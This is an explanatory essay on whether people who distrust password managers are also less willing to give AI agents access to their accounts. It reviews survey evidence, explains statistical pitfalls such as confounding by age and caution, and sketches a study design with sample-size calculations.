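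People who avoid password managers would seem more cautious with agents if researchers counted only whether they granted account access, but more careless if researchers counted only passwords typed into chats. Researchers need to record which ways of giving an agent a login each person had available, as well as which one they chose.

Vault-filled logins are easier to adopt for people with a built-in password manager. Someone who has saved passwords in Chrome for years already has the logins Google's agent needs, whatever they think of password managers. Access can also vary by account. People who keep their bank password out of the vault can't use a vault-filled login at the bank, although that may be the account where they most need the protection.

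1Password says Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, hopes that agents that ask before signing in will appeal to people who have never given an agent access to their accounts. That seems plausible for someone who already uses 1Password and worries mainly about the password. Someone who distrusts password managers would first have to move their logins into one, and so trust a second company, before trying the agent.

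## Whether one distrust predicts the other in the same people

If the people who distrust password managers also distrust AI agents, having a password manager fill in the agent's logins will reassure few of them. A search in late 2026 found no study or survey that compares people who trust or use password managers with people who don't on their willingness to give an AI agent access. The search didn't cover every organisation that runs surveys, such as Pew Research Center or the British regulator Ofcom, so a suitable dataset may exist.

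### Surveys that cover both subjects

The closest candidate is *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), produced by the company CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit. In May 2025 they surveyed 7,000 people in seven countries. About 43% used a password manager, 16% had stopped and 41% had never used one. Of the roughly 4,000 people who didn't use one, 41% gave distrust as a reason. The survey also covered trust in companies to implement AI responsibly. 45% of participants reported high trust and 28% reported distrust.

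CybSafe could check whether non-users who distrust password managers are also less likely to trust companies to develop AI responsibly. Its chapters on passwords and AI break the answers down by generation but don't compare the two kinds of distrust. The comparison would leave out people who use a password manager despite distrusting it, because only non-users gave reasons. Someone can also trust companies to develop AI responsibly without wanting to give an AI agent access to their bank account.

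The next edition, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), surveyed 5,000 adults in five countries. Its headline findings cover how many people use AI (80%) and how many share company information with it, but not whether they would give an agent access to an account.

Two other surveys come close to testing this. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, describes a 2025 survey of more than 6,700 consumers that covered both password habits and distrust of AI agents. But the habits it measured, such as reusing passwords, are a poor sign of distrust in password managers, because people who have one also reuse passwords. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked chatbot users in Britain which other programs their chatbot could access. Its questionnaire is published,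 so someone could repeat the survey and add a few questions about password managers. They would also need to include people who don't use chatbots, whom the original survey left out.

### What separate results can't show

Even two percentages from the same survey show little about how the answers overlap. WatchGuard, a security company, found that 63% of respondents used a password manager and 64% used AI tools for work without approval. These add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents must do both, and as many as 63% could. If 27% do both, then 43% of password-manager users and everyone without a password manager use unapproved AI. If 63% do, then all password-manager users use unapproved AI, but only about 3% of people without a password manager do.

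Combining correlations from separate studies has a similar problem. In an invented example, distrust of password managers correlates at 0.3 with general distrust of technology in one study, and general distrust correlates at 0.4 with refusing agents in another. Multiplying these gives 0.12, but that is the correlation between distrust of password managers and refusing agents only if general distrust fully explains the relationship between them.

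If *a* and *b* are the two known correlations, the missing one, *r*, must satisfy

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *r* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, the square root is √(0.91 × 0.84), or about 0.87, so *r* could be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.99. The range is wide because general distrust accounts for only 9% of the variation in distrust of password managers (0.3²) and 16% of the variation in refusing agents (0.4²). The two studies don't show how the remaining variation in one is related to the remaining variation in the other. A weak negative correlation between the two remainders, about −0.14, would make *r* zero.

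The two studies' correlations would guarantee a positive link only if *a*² + *b*² were greater than 1, for example if both were above 0.71. Correlations between general traits and attitudes to AI can be far smaller. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports correlations of 0.05 to 0.19, in four samples, between enjoyment of thinking hard and attitude to AI.

Language models can't reliably supply the missing answers by simulating survey participants. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scores models on how closely their simulated answers reproduce correlations already found in people. *PrivacySIM* (2026) also tests simulated privacy choices, including whether to share a bank password with an AI assistant. But nobody has published the correlation between distrusting password managers and refusing to give AI agents account access, so a simulated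 one can't be checked.

### Age, skill and past losses

Even with data on both attitudes from the same people, a correlation might have little to do with distrust, because age alone could produce it. In CybSafe's survey, the share of people who prefer to write their passwords in a notebook rises from 25% of Gen Z and Millennials to 34% of Gen X and 44% of Baby Boomers. The share who use no AI tools rises from 11% of Gen Z to 21% of Millennials, 39% of Gen X and 69% of Baby Boomers.

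Suppose these four generations are equally large and, within each one, people who keep a notebook are just as likely to use AI as everyone else. Across all four, 40% of the people with notebooks would still not use AI, compared with 32% of the others. That is a correlation of about 0.08, or two-thirds of the 0.12 in the invented example. Age could similarly affect a study of distrust of password managers and reluctance to give agents a login, though these attitudes are not the same as keeping a notebook and not using AI.

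Technical skill may also make people more likely to use both password managers and AI agents. Mayer and colleagues found that people who know how password managers work are more likely to use one. These people probably find agents easier to set up, but understanding what an agent can do may lead them to refuse it access to their accounts.

Recognising a risk doesn't always make people careful. In a 2024 survey in Bitwarden's *The Survey Room*, 78% of developers identified AI as a security risk, yet Bitwarden says developers continued to enter credentials and other sensitive data into tools such as ChatGPT. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) covers how software practitioners respond when agents request permission, and records their years of IT experience. It could help researchers write better questions, but all its participants worked in software, so it can't show how they differ from people with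 little technical skill.

Income could have a similar effect. In a 2026 survey of 7,861 people in eight countries, those with high incomes were the most likely to use a password manager, according to NordPass, which sells one. People with high incomes can also more easily afford a paid agent and recover from a loss if it misuses an account.

The effect of past breaches is harder to predict. Someone whose reused password was stolen might start using a password manager and become wary of agents. Someone affected by the LastPass breach might become wary of agents and also give up password managers. Researchers should therefore ask whether a breach occurred, what was stolen, and how.

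Studies also need to separate the effect of past losses from the effect of age. ASIS's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 44% of participants in the 2025 *Oh, Behave!* survey had lost data or money to cybercrime, including more than half of Gen Z and Millennials, the generations that use AI most. A simple comparison might therefore find that victims are more willing to use agents, even if their losses had made each of them less willing.

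### Caution can reverse the link

Someone who is careful about security has good reason to use a password manager and to refuse an agent access to their accounts. Someone who cares less may reuse one password everywhere and let any agent sign in. If enough people fit these two patterns, those who avoid password managers will give agents more access than those who use them.

In the invented example below, half of 1,000 people are cautious, and they are more likely than the rest both to use a password manager and to refuse agents account access.

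| | Password-manager users who refuse agents | People without a password manager who refuse agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious people | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Less cautious people | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Everyone | 310 of 500 (62%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

Among equally cautious people, those without a password manager are 10 percentage points more likely to refuse agents, as we would expect if distrust of password managers carried over to agents. But when everyone is counted together, those without a password manager are 14 points less likely to refuse. A study that didn't measure caution would therefore get the direction wrong for both more and less cautious people.

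There is weak evidence that caution works like this. In CybSafe's survey, 70% of Baby Boomers said they used unique passwords for important accounts all or most of the time, compared with 53% of Gen Z. Baby Boomers were also the most likely to use a second factor regularly, and much less likely than younger people to use AI. But many kept their passwords in a notebook, so their caution didn't always lead to a password manager.

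Bitwarden's 2026 poll of over 2,400 members of its community suggests the same. These members are presumably more attached to password managers than most people, and their two most popular AI tools were Duck.ai and Brave Leo, which their makers promote as private. However, neither tool got more than 14% of the vote, and the poll had no comparison group of people who avoid password managers. People who choose a private chatbot may also still give an agent access to their accounts.

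If distrust is part of what makes people cautious, comparing only equally cautious people removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure. They should therefore report the correlation both before and after adjusting for caution. The unadjusted correlation shows whether distrust of password managers predicts who will refuse agents, which is enough for a company deciding whom to reassure. The adjusted correlation helps to show whether distrust itself might be the reason people refuse.

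### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

People's reasons for refusing password managers and agents only partly overlap. Lee and See's three grounds for trust help to show where.

| Ground | Objections to password managers | Objections to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | They can't keep hackers out, or they slow the phone down | They invent facts, or they aren't capable enough |
| Process | They keep every password in one place | They can read passwords on the screen, or they act without asking |
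| Purpose | The company may want the passwords for itself | The agent may not act in the shopper's interest |

Objections to performance overlap the least, since password managers don't invent facts as agents can. Even a worry about hackers can affect the two decisions differently. In CybSafe's survey, 54% of people who didn't use a password manager felt that using one wouldn't stop cybercriminals. Someone who thinks criminals will get in regardless might also refuse to give agents access, or might see no point in refusing.

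Objections to process overlap more, because a password vault and a signed-in browser can each expose many accounts at once. Objections to purpose are the most likely to carry over from password managers to AI agents, particularly when one company makes both products.

In CybSafe's survey, 66% of the people who didn't use a password manager preferred their own methods because they felt more in control. This was the most common reason, and it doesn't fit any of the three grounds. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study also didn't want to give an agent tasks they preferred to handle themselves. The wish for control may therefore connect the two refusals better than distrust does. It is closer to the theory's prediction about self-confidence, although some people may say they want control because they don't trust the software. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right if a study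 records only that someone refused both.

### A study that could decide the matter

A direct test would start by asking people about their password managers a week or two before any agent requests account access. If both subjects were covered in one session, people might try to make their answers consistent. The researchers would explain what a password manager is, then ask everyone which one they use, if any, which passwords they keep out of it, and how much they trust it on performance, process and purpose.

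These trust questions are as necessary for people who use password managers as for those who don't, because people may use one without trusting it much. TechRadar surveyed 1,000 people and found that about three-quarters used a password manager, but most didn't seem very confident that it would keep their details safe. People may also use one because their employer chose it. Bitwarden reports that 2.4 times as many employees use its software regularly when their company requires it.

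The first session would also measure other factors that might distort the result. Researchers could measure caution about security with SA-6, an existing scale of security attitudes. *CIDER* (2026) and *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) both use a 12-question scale of people's need for privacy and a four-question scale of attitudes to AI. Both also include a question on how often people use agents, with separate answers for people who use only chatbots and people who have never used any AI. Age, income, past breaches and confidence in doing the task by hand are easy to add. A short test measures technical skill better than asking people how skilled they are.

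A survey could help separate the explanations by also asking people how much they trust machines in general and an unrelated machine, such as a self-parking car. If a general disposition leads people to refuse both password managers and AI agents, the correlation should mostly disappear among people who are equally inclined to trust machines. If the correlation remains, trust transfer becomes more likely, but not proven.

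In the second session, participants would make a real choice about an account they already have. An agent might offer to look for a 20-dollar refund in their account at an online shop. Beforehand, participants would rate how much they trusted the agent with that task and how useful they expected it to be. The study's software would record whether they granted access and stop before the agent entered the account. Everyone would then receive 20 dollars and an explanation. A university's name might make people more trusting, as it did for some of the beginners who tried 1Password, so the request should look as much as possible like one from an ordinary company.

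Measuring a real choice matters because predictions of use can be too high or too low. Far more people at one university said they might accept a free password manager than used the free one at another. *The efficiency-gain illusion* found the opposite for AI, which people used for tasks more often than others predicted.

Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of two ways of giving the agent access without a password manager, either signing in by hand or approving a limited token. Afterwards, people with a password manager would also receive a request to fill in a login from their vault, which they could approve or deny as 1Password's customers do. If distrust of password managers predicted refusal only for the vault request, that distrust probably wouldn't have carried over to the agent. Nobody should have to type a real password into a chat for the study. Anyone who refused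 would get a short explanation and a second chance to decide, in case they had misunderstood the request.

The expected correlation determines how many people the study needs. With the usual 5% threshold for a reliable result, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to *r* when *r* is small. For *r* = 0.12 this gives about 540 people. With only 200, the chance of detecting the link would be about 39%, so a small study that found nothing would prove very little. With 540 people, a measured correlation of zero would make a true correlation above about 0.08 unlikely.

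A correlation of 0.12 is small. If half of all participants refused access, about 54% of people with above-average distrust of password managers would refuse, compared with 46% of the rest. That wouldn't help much in predicting what any one person would do.

The figure of 540 people is a minimum, because the formula assumes that researchers can measure willingness on a continuous scale. If people can only accept or refuse, and half do each, researchers need about 850 people to detect the same underlying correlation. To show that a correlation of 0.12 on one route is absent on another, they would need roughly 1,080 people on each route, even with a continuous scale.

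All this would show whether one distrust predicts the other, but not whether changing the first would change the second. To test that, researchers could give a free password manager to a random half of the people who avoid one, then ask everyone a few months later to give an AI agent access to an account. They could model this on the 1Password trial by Arias Cabarcos and Mayer and add a comparison group. If the free software raised the share who granted access from 40% to 50%, detecting the difference would take about 385 people in each half. The request should again use a route that needs no password manager, because otherwise the software could raise that share just by giving people another way to grant access.
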